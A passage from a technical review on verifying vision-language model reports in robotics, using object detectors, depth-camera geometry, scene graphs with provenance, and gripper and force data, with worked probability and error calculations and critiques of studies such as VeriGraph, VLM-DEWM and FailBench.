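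A milder version shows the VLM the detections and lets it write freely. *TrySee* (Hofele, Trapp and colleagues, 2026) lays coloured masks over the objects in a robot's camera images and asks a VLM whether the last step of a task worked. In an aircraft cockpit full of buttons and dials, the VLM gave the right verdict 51.2% of the time without masks, about what guessing would achieve, and 61.0% with masks on every control. When it saw the plain image first and could request masks for the controls it needed, it reached 80.5%. The sample is small, since the last two percentages fit 25 and 33 correct verdicts out of 41, but Hofele and colleagues give a reasonable explanation that the VLM attended to the wrong masks when there were so many.

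They drew the cockpit masks by hand, so this test doesn't measure the effect of bad masks. Their recycling robot used a real detector trained on 181 labelled examples, and requesting masks raised the share of correct verdicts from 89.2% to 97.3%. For the kitchen, this suggests sending the VLM only the masks of the mug and the tray. However, the detections used to make those masks would then no longer be an independent check on the VLM's answer.

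### Objects that are not there

A robot's report can include an absent object because the instruction mentioned it. For example, a model told to put the knives in the dishwasher may plan as if there were one, even if the kitchen has none. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene did not match. The models received a task and, in most tests, a written list of the objects present. They had to turn the task into goals such as "book inside carton", not answer whether an object existed.

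Error rates were highest when the list of objects in the prompt included none of those required for the task. In VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, GPT-4o included 61% of the missing objects in its goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%. In BEHAVIOR, a simulator with more literal instructions, the rates were 10%, 0% and 0%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks like "write an email", where the model has to infer the need for a computer and a keyboard and may include them even if the room has neither. Newer models may do better, but these errors did not come from visual perception, since the models received the list as text.

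Telling the model about the mistake helped only partly. Llama 3 8B mentioned 66% of the objects missing from the scene at first, 59% after general advice to stick to the scene, and still 25% after feedback that named the objects it had invented. Qwen 14B still mentioned 42% after the same specific feedback. A program that compares every object in a plan with the scene list would catch all of these errors, because the simulator's list is complete and correct. A robot has to build its list with a detector, which misses some objects and misidentifies others.

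Such a comparison can also miss substituted objects. When told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower. An existence check would pass that plan because every object in it exists. Only a comparison with the original instruction would reveal the substitution.

Detectors can also report objects that aren't there. If there is no mug, the best match for "mug" may be a jar, and if the jar's score is high enough, the detector draws a box around it labeled "mug". Patil and colleagues' POPE results allow an estimate of how often such errors get through. Their Woodpecker-style pipeline confirmed 79% of present objects, but it also accepted about 5% of absent objects in the random setting, 12% in the popular one and 18% in the adversarial one. Yin and colleagues' results imply similar rates, 3% to 7% for random objects and 13% to 17% for adversarial ones.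 These are error rates for whole pipelines, so some of the errors come from the language models, and the detector's own rate could be higher or lower.

The adversarial figure is the best guide for a robot because a VLM rarely hallucinates objects that don't fit the scene. It instead reports plausible ones, such as a spoon beside a bowl, and there are usually similar objects nearby that the detector could mistake for a spoon.

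Longer phrases can also lead a detector to mark the wrong object. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called GSVA that could decline to mark anything if it found no match. Asked for a person in white, it still marked a person in black near a white wall. Similarly, "red mug" could produce a box around a blue mug beside a red kettle. Guo and colleagues trained their own model on 500,000 false descriptions and 300,000 true ones, so that it either outlines the object or rejects the description and explains why. A kitchen robot can use a simpler method, searching for "mug" and then measuring the colour of the pixels inside the mug's outline.

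### How much a detection should count

Suppose that 90% of a VLM's claims that an object exists are true, and that the detector fires on 85% of present objects and 5% of absent ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The detector returns a box for 765 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones. It returns nothing for the other 135 true claims and 95 false ones. The probability that the mug exists is therefore

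- 765 / (765 + 5) = 99.4% if the detector fires,
- 135 / (135 + 95) = 59% if it does not.

A detection is strong evidence that a reported mug exists, but the mug is more likely than not to exist even when the detector doesn't find it. A robot that rejected every claim without a detection would reject 230 claims, 135 of which would be true. Woodpecker has this problem when it treats a missing detection as grounds for stating "There is no mug".

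The calculation assumes that the detector and the VLM make their errors independently; if the same jar fools both, a detection is weaker evidence. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to the adversarial 18% lowers the probability after a detection only from 99.4% to 97.7%, but it lets 18 of the 100 false claims pass instead of 5.

A failure to detect the mug is more informative if the robot can use its depth camera to check whether it had a clear view. The software compares the expected distance to the tray's surface along each line of sight with the measured distance. If the measured surface is much nearer, something such as the kettle is in the way. The detector could not have seen a mug behind it, so the missing detection is not evidence against a mug and the probability stays at 90%. If the camera measures the bare surface of the tray everywhere, no mug of ordinary size can be on it.

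Separate miss rates for clear and blocked views make this precise. If the detector misses only 3% of mugs in plain view, the claims it fails to confirm with a clear view include 27 true ones and 95 false ones, so the probability that such a claim is true falls to 22%. Moving the camera and looking again helps for the same reason. With the original rates, a second look that finds no mug would lower the probability from 59% to 18%, provided that misses in the two views have unrelated causes. They may not, because a mug that is too small in the image from one side of the counter is probably too small from the other side as well.

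Counting also needs depth, because the detector may draw two boxes on one mug, or one on the mug and another on its reflection in the kettle. If the depth points in two boxes occupy the same 10 cm of space, the boxes belong to one object. A single box is never enough to support the claim "there is only one red mug", which also requires a clear view of every place where a second could stand.

### From depth to "on", "in" and "near"

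Let *Z* be a pixel's measured distance along the camera's axis and *f* the focal length in pixels. If the pixel lies *u* columns and *v* rows from the image centre, the point's other two coordinates are

*X* = *uZ* / *f* and *Y* = *vZ* / *f*.

The software then uses the camera's mounting position to convert all points to coordinates with one axis pointing straight up. The detector's box also contains some of the tray and the wall behind the mug, so the software needs an outline to find the points that belong to the mug. A segmentation program can produce this outline from the box, as in Hofele and colleagues' recycling robot. Trimming a few pixels from the outline's edge helps, because depth cameras often produce points there that lie between the object and the background.

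To check "on", the software fits a plane to the points of the tray and measures how far the bottom of the mug is above it. A camera looking down at the tray can't see the bottom of the mug, so the software subtracts the mug's known height from the height of its rim. If an upright mug is 100 mm tall and its rim is 112 mm above the tray, the gap is 12 mm. Without a known height, the software has to use the lowest visible points on the mug's side, which may be well above its base. The software also compares the mug's centre with the edge of the tray as seen from above. It then applies the three-way rule for support, contradiction and no verdict to the gap.

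To check "in", the software counts how many of the object's points lie inside the container. The visible points of an open drawer cover its front edge and perhaps part of its floor, so a shape built from them alone is too small and can exclude a spoon at the back. The drawer's dimensions from a drawing or an earlier scan give a better boundary.

Software can judge whether two objects are "near" each other by the smallest distance between their sets of points. One stray point can make this distance too small, so for two objects on a counter it is sensible to ignore the closest 1% of point pairs. The camera sees only the front of each object, and hidden parts may be closer together than the visible ones, so the true distance is at most the measured one, apart from measurement error. A measured 5 cm between a person's hand and the robot's arm therefore shows that they are near each other, but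 a measured 40 cm doesn't show that the person is far from the arm, because their elbow may be hidden behind it. When one of the objects is a person, the software should keep the closest points, since a stray point causes only a short stop.

### How depth error grows

Many depth cameras are stereo cameras. They have two lenses a fixed distance *B* apart, called the baseline, and the same point appears at slightly different columns in the two images. This difference, the disparity *d*, is larger for nearer points:

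*Z* = *fB* / *d*.

A small error Δ*d* in matching the two images changes the distance by about

Δ*Z* ≈ *Z*² Δ*d* / (*fB*).

Stereo depth error grows with the square of the distance. The table assumes a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, a baseline of 5 cm and a matching error of 0.1 pixel. The last column gives the width that one pixel covers at each distance.

| Distance | Disparity | Depth error | Width of one pixel |
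|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 pixels | 3 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 2 m | 16 pixels | 12.5 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 3 m | 10.7 pixels | 28 mm | 4.7 mm |

Suppose "on" allows a gap of up to 10 mm, the camera looks straight down, and the builder takes these errors as the largest to expect. At 1 m, a measured gap of 7 mm or less supports the claim, and a gap of more than 13 mm contradicts it. At 3 m, even a measured gap of zero is inconclusive, because the true gap could be 28 mm, and only a measured gap above 38 mm contradicts the claim. At that distance, the test can still detect a mug held high over the tray, but it can't confirm that a mug is standing on the tray.

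The figures are optimistic in two ways. The gap is the difference between two measured heights, so if the height errors are independent, the gap's typical error is about 1.4 times that of a single height. A matching error as low as 0.1 pixel also requires visible texture. On a plain white mug, the matching error might be 0.5 pixel, which gives an error of 16 mm at 1 m. Averaging over many points reduces random noise, but by less than the number of points suggests, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors.

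A camera's position can matter more than its type. From above, the gap lies along the line of sight, so measuring it is subject to the full depth error. From the side, the gap appears within the image, where the error grows only in proportion to distance. At 3 m, a 10 mm gap is about two pixels high, which is still hard to measure but much better than measuring it with a depth error of 28 mm. To check "on", a builder should put at least one camera near the height of the tray. Time-of-flight cameras, which measure how long light takes to return, do not follow the stereo formula, so their error figures have to come from the manufacturer or a test.

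### Glass, reflections, hidden parts and calibration

A missing distance does less damage than a wrong one, because software can respond to it by giving no verdict. Glass often produces wrong distances. The camera may match the tray seen through a drinking glass and return the tray's distance, so the tray looks empty. With a polished metal tray, the camera can return the distance of a reflection, which puts part of the tray's surface several centimetres too low and makes the mug appear to float.

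A detector can often recognise a glass from its outline in the colour image. If it finds a glass but the depth points inside the outline are missing or match the tray behind it, the software should count the detection as evidence that the glass exists and leave its position undecided. It should therefore not rule out a transparent object because the depth data shows a bare tray. For shiny trays, the software can check how well the depth points fit a plane and skip the gap measurement if too many lie below it.

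The gripper causes much of the occlusion. Just after the robot has put the mug down, its fingers still surround it and hide the base, at the moment when the control software has to check whether the mug is on the tray. Moving the arm back 20 cm before taking the picture takes a second or two and gives a better result than any processing of the blocked view. If the fingers remain in the outline, the software may mistake their lowest points for the base of the mug.

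Unlike noise, calibration errors don't average out. If someone bumps the camera and turns it by half a degree, a point 1 m away shifts by about 9 mm and a point 3 m away by 26 mm. The mug and the tray shift almost together, so their relative position changes by less than 3 mm across a 30 cm tray. The error between the mug and the gripper is much larger if the gripper's position comes from the joint angles, which the bump did not affect. A check on "the mug is on the tray" can therefore still work when a check on "the gripper is clear of the mug" is off by 9 mm.

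The robot can use the same difference to detect the problem. From time to time, it can hold its gripper in view and compare the position measured by the camera with the position calculated from the joint angles. If the two differ by more than the expected depth error, every check that combines camera and joint measurements should return no verdict until someone recalibrates the camera.

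## Checking remembered state with scene graphs

Detectors and depth cameras can only test claims about things in view. When the kitchen robot turns towards the sink, its report may still include "the drawer is closed", and the only evidence left is what the robot stored when it last faced the drawer. Many designs store this in a scene graph.

### Building, updating and querying a graph

The graph can be built from measurements. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) presents VAP-TAMP, a system in which the robot first explores the rooms and combines its colour and depth images into a single point cloud. A segmentation program divides the cloud into objects. Each object becomes a node with a centre, a bounding box and a numerical summary of its appearance, which lets software find it from a text phrase. The system then applies geometric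 rules to every pair of objects to add the edges "on", "inside" and "near".

The other way to build the graph is with a VLM. In *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024), the model receives an image, a list of permitted object names and the relations "in" and "on", and returns the whole graph. This method needs no depth camera, but every edge is unverified VLM output, just like the sentences in a report.

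After an action, software can update the graph with the action's expected result. After the action of picking up a mug, for example, it deletes "mug on counter" and adds "robot holding mug". The new entry is a prediction until a sensor confirms it. When a new picture arrives, the software has to match each observed object with a stored one and correct its position. If the matching fails, the graph may contain the same mug twice, in its old place and its new one.

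A program can check "the drawer is closed" by comparing the claim with the state stored in the drawer's node. Whether a match supports the claim depends on where the stored state came from. "Closed, measured by the depth camera at 14:02" is evidence. "Closed, expected result of a push at 14:02" is an unconfirmed prediction, and "closed, according to the VLM at 14:02" is an earlier claim by the same model whose report is being checked. The stored state is "closed" in all three cases, so each entry should also include its source and time.

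### Testing a planned action

A precondition is a claim that must be true before an action, and an effect is one that should be true afterwards. Before the robot picks up a cup from a table, VAP-TAMP requires that the cup is on the table, the robot can reach it and the gripper is empty. The expected effects are that the robot is holding the cup and the cup is no longer on the table.

VeriGraph checks each action's preconditions using only the scene graph. When its planner, the language model GPT-4, proposes moving a plate, a program checks that the plate is in the graph and that nothing rests on it. If so, the program replaces the plate's "on" edge with a new one and tests the next action on the updated graph. If a check fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again. These checks take almost no time compared with a model call, and they catch mistakes such as lifting a plate with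 a cup still on it.

However, if the VLM missed the cup when it wrote the graph, the plate passes the test and the cup falls. Ekpo and colleagues measured how often three VLMs made such errors. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed. A perfect score is 1.

| Scene | Model | Objects (F1) | Relations (F1) | Whole graph correct |
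|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | LLaVA | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Blocks | GPT-4V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Kitchen | LLaVA | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Kitchen | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.59 | 4% |
| Kitchen | GPT-4V | 0.98 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Tableware | LLaVA | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Tableware | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Tableware | GPT-4V | 0.99 | 0.95 | 89% |

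Even GPT-4V made at least one mistake in about a third of the kitchen graphs. Its scores may also be too high, because people made the reference graphs by correcting GPT-4V's own drafts, and any error they missed would count as a correct answer. All three models are now out of date, so the table can't show how accurate a current VLM would be. To measure that, a builder would need to repeat the test with the chosen model on pictures of the actual workspace, labeled from scratch by a person.

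Errors in the graph also limited how much the checks helped. A plan counted as successful if the graph matched the goal after the planned moves. With checking and replanning, success rose from 35% to 65% on the stacking task and from 67% to 86% at arranging blocks to match a picture. It rose only from 50% to 55% in the kitchen scenes, and it fell from 73% to 65% on written instructions. Ekpo and colleagues attribute the fall partly to wrong graphs, and nearly all plans succeeded when they supplied correct ones. In the demonstrations on a real robot, the arm carried out finished plans without feedback, so the percentages don't measure how often real plates ended up in the right place.

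### VLM-DEWM

*VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing the VLM's stated beliefs against stored positions as well as a graph. The system, designed for factory robots, stores each object's position and orientation in one layer and its label, state and relations in another. It also records the task's progress and what the robot is doing, such as "holding the gear".

For every step, the VLM has to fill in a JSON record with these fields:

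- the proposed action, such as "Grasp(blue_block_1)",
- a belief about the world, such as "A is on B",
- a causal assumption about what the action will bring about, such as "the robot is holding A",
- its confidence and a fallback plan.

The system runs three tests on the record before the robot moves. The first checks the format. The second rejects the record if any object named in the action or the belief is missing from the store. The third compares the belief with the stored positions. It accepts "A is on B" if A's centre is above B and the gap between them is small, "inside" if A's box lies within B's, and "near" if the distance between their centres is below a limit. If a record fails, the system asks the VLM for another one, up to a maximum number of attempts.

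The paper's appendix on validation lists no physical test for "open", "closed", "full" or "clean". The validation described there would accept a belief that the drawer is closed as long as the store contains a drawer.

The robot's own sensors can cancel a change to the store during an action:

| Action | Precondition | Change to the store | Sensor reading that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Nothing on top of the object | Robot holds the object, which is no longer on its support | Gripper width above a limit |
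| Place | Robot holds the object | Object is on the destination, gripper is free | Force above a limit |
| Insert | Parts are aligned | Part is inserted, gripper is free | Torque above a limit, or a stall |

For the Franka arm used in the tests, a grip force below 5 N after closing counts as a failed grasp, an external force above 15 N during transport as a collision, and a torque above 2 Nm during insertion as a jam. The store keeps the change only if the controller reports success and a new observation also shows the expected result. For example, a picked object must move with the gripper, and a placed one must stay still at its destination.

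If either condition fails, the store goes back to its state before the action. Tang and colleagues borrow this idea from databases, which undo a transaction that fails halfway. The restored state can still be wrong, though. If the mug slips out of the gripper and falls to the floor, the rollback deletes the false entry "robot holding mug" but restores "mug on counter", which is now also false. Entries about objects involved in a failed action should therefore not be used to confirm or reject a report until the robot has looked again. VLM-DEWM looks again after a collision and before any action on an object.

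After a failure, a program compares the causal assumption with the observed state. If the robot should be holding the gear but its gripper is empty, a fixed rule classifies the failure as a slip or a gripper fault. The program also flags any object more than 5 cm from its expected position. The VLM then uses these differences to plan a recovery.

### What the gains measure

In a simulated town, the robot explored for 240 steps and then answered 50 questions. State tracking, the share of out-of-view objects whose stored state is correct, was 92.7% for VLM-DEWM. It was 56.1% for SAGE, which stores its memory as text dialogue, and 29.3% for the VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro without an external store. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a stronger model cannot explain the difference. The paper's abstract also reports that recovery improved from below 5% to 95%.

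The simulator supplied perfect object outlines and exact positions, and Tang and colleagues describe this task as a test on static data. The result is good evidence that a structured store loses less information than a long text log, but the task doesn't test the drawer problem, in which the world changes while the robot is looking elsewhere.

Another test used 50 trials of a simulated assembly task with more than ten steps, in which objects moved only when the robot moved them. VLM-DEWM completed 94% of these trials and SAGE 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone completed 28% and tracked 40% of the out-of-view states, while GPT-5 alone completed 12% and tracked 35%. These recent VLMs thus still needed an external store to track out-of-view states.

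The recovery figure comes from 60 trials on a real arm. In 20 of them, the researchers caused a failure by making a part slip, adding an obstacle or moving the target. VLM-DEWM succeeded in 95% of trials, and the results table lists 0% for all the baselines. If the 95% covers all 60 trials, VLM-DEWM failed in three. Tang and colleagues count 17 correct diagnoses among the 20 induced failures, which leaves three without a correct diagnosis. These may be the same three trials, in which case the success rate in the trials that needed recovery was 17 out of 20, or 85%.

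The baselines' 0% is also hard to interpret. If they ran the same 60 trials, they failed even the 40 in which nobody caused a failure, so their score doesn't measure recovery alone. Baseline VLMs without a memory consistently mistook a slipped part for a successful placement, because the gripper is empty in both cases. A stored record that the robot was still carrying the part can distinguish the two.

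The researchers also removed components one at a time and ran 20 trials on the real arm with each version:

| Version | Task success | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95% | 54 |
| Without stored positions | 0% | – |
| Without the semantic graph | 0% | – |
| Without the task record | 90% | 266 |
| Without the record of the current interaction | 55% | – |

When someone moved an object, the version without stored positions kept using the old edge and reached for the wrong place. Tang and colleagues didn't run a version without the tests before each action, because they treat the JSON record as an essential part of the system. The experiments therefore don't show how many false beliefs the tests stopped or how many true ones they blocked.

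### The drawer after four minutes

Suppose the robot's depth camera shows that the drawer is closed at 14:02, and the robot then turns to the sink. At 14:04 someone walks past the drawer. At 14:06 the VLM reports "the drawer is closed", and the robot's next movement will take its arm through the space an open drawer would occupy. A simple lookup supports the claim because the stored state is still "closed".

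An invented example shows how strong that support is. If the original measurement is right 98% of the time and one passer-by in sixteen leaves the drawer open, the probability that it is closed now is about 0.98 × 15/16 = 92%. That may be enough for telling someone where the spoons are, but an 8% risk of hitting the drawer is too high when a new look takes about two seconds. If the depth test finds the front flush with the cabinet for 97% of closed drawers and 2% of open ones, a flush reading raises the probability to 99.8%.

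VLM-DEWM has several rules for old entries, but all of them could miss this drawer. The system lowers its confidence in an entry by 5% whenever the robot scans that part of the workspace and fails to find the object, so it marks an entry as uncertain after ten misses. A robot facing the sink doesn't scan the drawer's area, so confidence in the drawer's entry stays the same. The system always looks again at an object before manipulating it, but here the robot is about to move the mug, not the drawer. Fixtures tagged as static don't lose positional certainty, and a builder might well tag a kitchen cabinet that way.

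For other objects, the system adds 0.001 m² to the variance of the stored position along each axis every time perception runs without detecting them. Perception runs at least every 10 seconds, so four minutes add at least 0.024 m², a standard deviation of about 15 cm. This growing variance is sensible for a mug that someone may have pushed aside, but it doesn't represent uncertainty about whether a drawer is open.

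Greater uncertainty can also make a false relation easier to accept. VLM-DEWM's contact test divides the squared distance between two objects' centres by their combined variance and accepts contact if the result is at most 7.815. The variance after four minutes out of view is large enough for the test to accept centres up to 43 cm apart. The test only checks whether the data are compatible with contact, and after four minutes almost any arrangement passes. The system applies a further support check to "on", but a test for contact alone should return no verdict once the uncertainty is larger than the distance that matters.

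Letting entries expire after events works better than letting them expire only after a fixed time. "The drawer is closed" can stay reliable for hours in an empty, locked kitchen, but it can become false in a second when someone is within reach of the handle. If the robot detects a person, it can assign "no verdict" to the entries for everything nearby that the person could have changed. A robot that cannot see behind itself also needs a time limit, because it may not detect everyone who comes near.

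### Comparing the scene with earlier successes

Writing preconditions by hand takes work, and some will be missing. *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the current scene graph with graphs from successful demonstrations of the same step. If none is similar enough, a language model looks for the likely problem and changes the plan. In one example, the robot is about to put lettuce into a bowl already full of wine, a mistake that a check after the action would catch too late.

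The similarity score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first compares the objects and their states, the second is the share of relations that match, and the third compares how many relations each object has. A score below 0.9 triggers replanning.

On simulated tasks designed to include irreversible failures, the method succeeded 70% of the time. The original REFLECT, which replans after the whole task, succeeded 20% of the time, and a version that looked for failures after each step succeeded 30% of the time. A robot without replanning never succeeded. In a separate test, the graph comparison detected 94% of failures, or 70% when the relations were left out. That test used 100 failure scenarios, so a program that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. A builder also needs to know how often the method stops a robot when nothing is wrong.

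A score for the whole graph can miss the one fact that matters. For example, an invented graph with ten objects and twelve relations might match a demonstration except that the drawer is open instead of closed. Even if the software gives the drawer a similarity of zero, the object score is 0.9 and the other two scores are 1, so the average is 0.97 and the robot continues. If the drawer is closed but there are two extra spoons on the counter, with one relation each, the object score falls to 10/12 and the relation score to 12/14. The average is then just under 0.9, and the robot replans. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by building graphs from information relevant to the current step, but a separate test of the drawer is still safer when the arm has to pass it.

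### Correcting the graph with a VLM

VAP-TAMP tests each precondition before an action and each expected new fact after it by asking a VLM about a current picture. The program turns a fact such as "cup on table" into five yes-or-no questions with the same intended meaning and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree, it asks whether the view is good enough. Otherwise the VLM suggests a direction, and the robot moves and tries again. When the final answer is no, the program corrects the scene graph and makes a new plan.

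In 100 trials on a real mobile robot, the system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 76% for OK-Robot and 69% for COWP, two earlier systems that also try to handle unexpected situations. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the trials. In simulation, the system completed 66.5% of tasks with tests before and after actions, 53.0% with only the tests after, and 41.5% with only the tests before. The tests after actions probably helped more because the simulation was designed to make half of all attempts to grasp or cut something fail. Asking about specific facts, such as whether the robot was holding the cup, also worked better than asking whether an action had succeeded, which is another reason to split reports into small claims.

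These percentages measure completed tasks, not how often the VLM replaced a true entry with a false one. Errors in the five answers are also not fully independent, because all five questions are about the same picture. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time, but if the same glare causes all five errors, the rate stays at 20%. For "open", two of the five questions are about whether the inside is visible. When the camera is low, the correct answer to both can be no for an open drawer, and one wrong answer among the other three is then enough to record it as closed.

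The system also returns only true or false, even when the robot runs out of permitted views, so a three-to-two vote on a poor picture can allow an action. Oloo and colleagues also use the VLM to answer "is the robot gripper empty?", although the gripper's own sensor could test this.

### Who wrote the graph

A builder has to find out who or what wrote each entry in a scene graph before treating agreement with the graph as evidence. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the graph, proposes a new arrangement of the objects and then judges whether the robot can produce it. Earlier transitions give GPT-4o some evidence about what worked, but it wrote the graphs of those transitions too.

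| Design | Source of the relations | Source of states such as "open" | What can correct an entry later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpo and colleagues | VLM | None, only "in" and "on" in the tests | Predicted effects of actions |
| Lee and colleagues | VLM | VLM, if the graph includes them | A new graph by the same VLM |
| Tang and colleagues | VLM, then tested against positions | VLM | New observations and geometry |
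| Yu and colleagues | Depth data and rules | CLIP, a model that matches images to phrases | A new graph before each step |
| Oloo and colleagues | Depth data and rules at first | VLM | VLM answers about new pictures |

If a VLM outputs "mug on tray" at 14:02 and again at 14:06, the match shows only that the two outputs are consistent. The mug may have been on the counter both times. VAP-TAMP can develop the same problem even though its scene graph starts from measurements, because each correction replaces a measured edge with a VLM's answer. After a long task, the graph may consist largely of VLM answers.

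Tang and colleagues answer this objection with VLM-DEWM, which stores the VLM's relations as hypotheses and tests them against measured positions after each action. If the VLM reported "mug on tray" and the depth camera then measures the mug 40 cm away from the tray, the system can reject that relation. The version without stored positions failed every trial, which is good evidence that they matter. The answer is convincing for "on" and "inside" when the robot has just looked.

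It is weaker for everything else. The described tests include no geometric test for "closed", so a false "closed" can stay in the graph even while the camera is pointing at an open drawer. New observations also can't correct an entry about something the robot hasn't looked at since the entry was made.

The positions aren't fully independent of the VLM either. It chooses which kinds of object the perception software looks for and rates the reliability of each new observation. A rating of "high" gives the observation a weight of 1, and "bad" gives it a weight of 0.01. Suppose a mug has moved 4 cm, and the stored position and the new measurement are equally uncertain. A "high" rating shifts the stored position by 2 cm, but a "bad" rating shifts it by only 0.4 mm. If the VLM tends to give low ratings to unexpected observations, the stored position will change little and will appear to confirm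 the old edge.

The system also instructs the VLM to treat the stored data as the "Single Source of Truth" and not to infer facts from images when the store already contains them. This prevents some made-up facts, but a VLM that follows the instruction will copy an outdated "closed" from the store into its belief. Comparing the belief with the store then catches only copying errors.

A builder can keep most of the benefit by using a VLM-written edge to guide the search for an object, but returning no verdict on claims based on that edge until a measurement has confirmed the edge. For the drawer, that means adding a depth test of the drawer front and storing the result with a timestamp. The VLM should also describe the current image before it is given the graph, so that its description can still contradict a stored entry.

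## Checking contact, completion and cause with joint and force data

Cameras and scene graphs can show that a mug is over a tray, but images are weaker evidence of whether the gripper has released it, whether the task is finished and why an earlier attempt failed. Data from the robot's joints, gripper and wrist sensor can help answer all three questions, yet many systems rely on a VLM that receives only video.

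### How well VLMs judge success from video

FailBench tests such judgements on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 with simulated ones. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the success or failure labels that came with the recordings. About three quarters of the failures happened in ordinary operation, and most of the others were staged or made by altering recordings of successes.

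Gemini 3 Flash had the best mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, and the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.75. They scored 0.90 and 0.95 on one set of staged errors, where a person drove the arm, but only 0.60 and 0.58 on recordings of an arm fitting parts into an assembly board and removing them. All thirteen judges averaged 0.52 on the assembly recordings, barely better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison. Later runs with other settings or cropped images reached only 0.65 at best.

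Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the judges do well when success depends on which object moved and badly when it depends on contact. The assembly scores fit this explanation, but the researchers did not label the recordings by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. They also suggest that judging the assembly tasks may require special knowledge of the board.

All five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they came from, although two of the differences were tiny. One of these judges, RoboFAC-7B, classified all 30 failures in a balanced test set as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have been almost as accurate.

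The researchers saw the bias towards declaring success in Gemma-4-31B's reasoning. In one recording, an apple falls from the gripper after about 63 seconds, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The model nevertheless described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl and answered "success". In another recording, some grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera view, but two other views show them on the table. The model received all three views and again answered "success", although the fingers had never closed.

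This reading covered a small share of one model's errors and followed no fixed procedure, so it can't show how common the bias is, but a count from the same test gives some evidence of it. Of 30 staged failures from REFLECT, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 in the main run and 17 in a later one. Gemma-4-31B recognised 22, and RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 because it classifies almost everything as a failure.

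It is not clear that more reasoning would help, since Gemma-4-31B wrote longer reasoning when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges reached 0.78 overall, but only 0.55 on assembly.

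### "My gripper is empty"

A gripper reading would have contradicted the verdict about the grapes, because fingers that have never closed can't be gripping anything. The software has to use the measured opening rather than the last command, because a gripper may still be holding an object after a command to open.

The wrist sensor's reading includes the weight of whatever the gripper is carrying. An object of mass *m* weighs *mg*, where *g* is 9.8 m/s², so a 0.3 kg mug adds about 2.9 N and a 20 g sponge about 0.2 N. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 N either way. A builder should replace this assumed figure by recording the empty gripper's reading in many arm positions. With that error, a reading of 2.9 N contradicts the report "my gripper is empty", but a reading of 0.2 N is consistent with both a sponge and an empty gripper. A reading of zero rules out objects heavier than about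 50 g, including the mug but not the sponge.

Averaging 100 readings cuts random noise to a tenth of that in a single reading if the noise is independent between readings, but it does not remove constant errors. If a gripper weighs 1 kg and the weight set in the software is wrong by 3%, every reading is off by 0.3 N, which is more than the sponge weighs. Comparing readings taken before and after the release, with the arm in the same position, removes this error. The arm also has to be still, because accelerating a 1 kg gripper at 2 m/s² takes 2 N, about two thirds of the mug's weight.

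The opening and the weight fail in different cases. The values below are examples for a gripper that has received a command to close.

| Situation | Finger opening | Extra weight at the wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the gripper | 0 mm | 0 N |
| Mug held by its sides | 70 mm | 2.9 N |
| Sponge between the fingers | 15 mm | 0.2 N |
| Mug hanging by its handle from one finger | 0 mm | 2.9 N |
| Sheet of paper between the fingers | 0.1 mm | 0.05 N |
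| Nothing in the gripper, fingers jammed | 70 mm | 0 N |

A sensible rule is to support "my gripper is empty" only if the fingers meet and the extra weight is zero to within measurement error. A clearly measurable extra weight contradicts the claim. If the fingers stay apart but no extra weight is detected, the gripper may be holding something light or may have jammed, so the check returns no verdict and the robot needs a camera image. A gripper holding a sheet of paper passes both tests, so a robot that handles paper or thin film always needs another check.

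The robot should move its gripper away from the mug before closing the fingers, since otherwise it may pick the mug up again. It can also collect evidence before letting go. As the arm lowers the mug, the weight measured at the wrist should fall from 2.9 N to about zero while the fingers are still closed, because something underneath has taken the load. The wrist sensor can't show whether the support is the tray, its rim or a spoon lying on it, so the claim "the mug rests on the tray" still needs the depth test of the mug's position.

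Joint motion gives less direct evidence. An arm that has hit something stops short of the commanded angle, and a heavier load makes the arm lag slightly behind the planned movement or need more motor torque. These effects can show that the load has changed or that something is in the way, but they don't identify the object.

### Which sensor records the cause of a failure

A builder needs to know whether a sensor contains the answer before asking a model to find it there. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured this in a simulator where they caused each failure themselves and therefore knew its cause. A simulated arm tried to pick up an object from a table and carry it to a goal. The researchers generated 2,200 failed attempts of each of these types:

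- **Grasp failures:** the object slips out during the lift because the grip is too weak, the object is too heavy or its surface has too little friction.
- **Detection failures:** the robot can't find the object because something hides it, it is absent, the light is dim or the instruction uses an unknown name.
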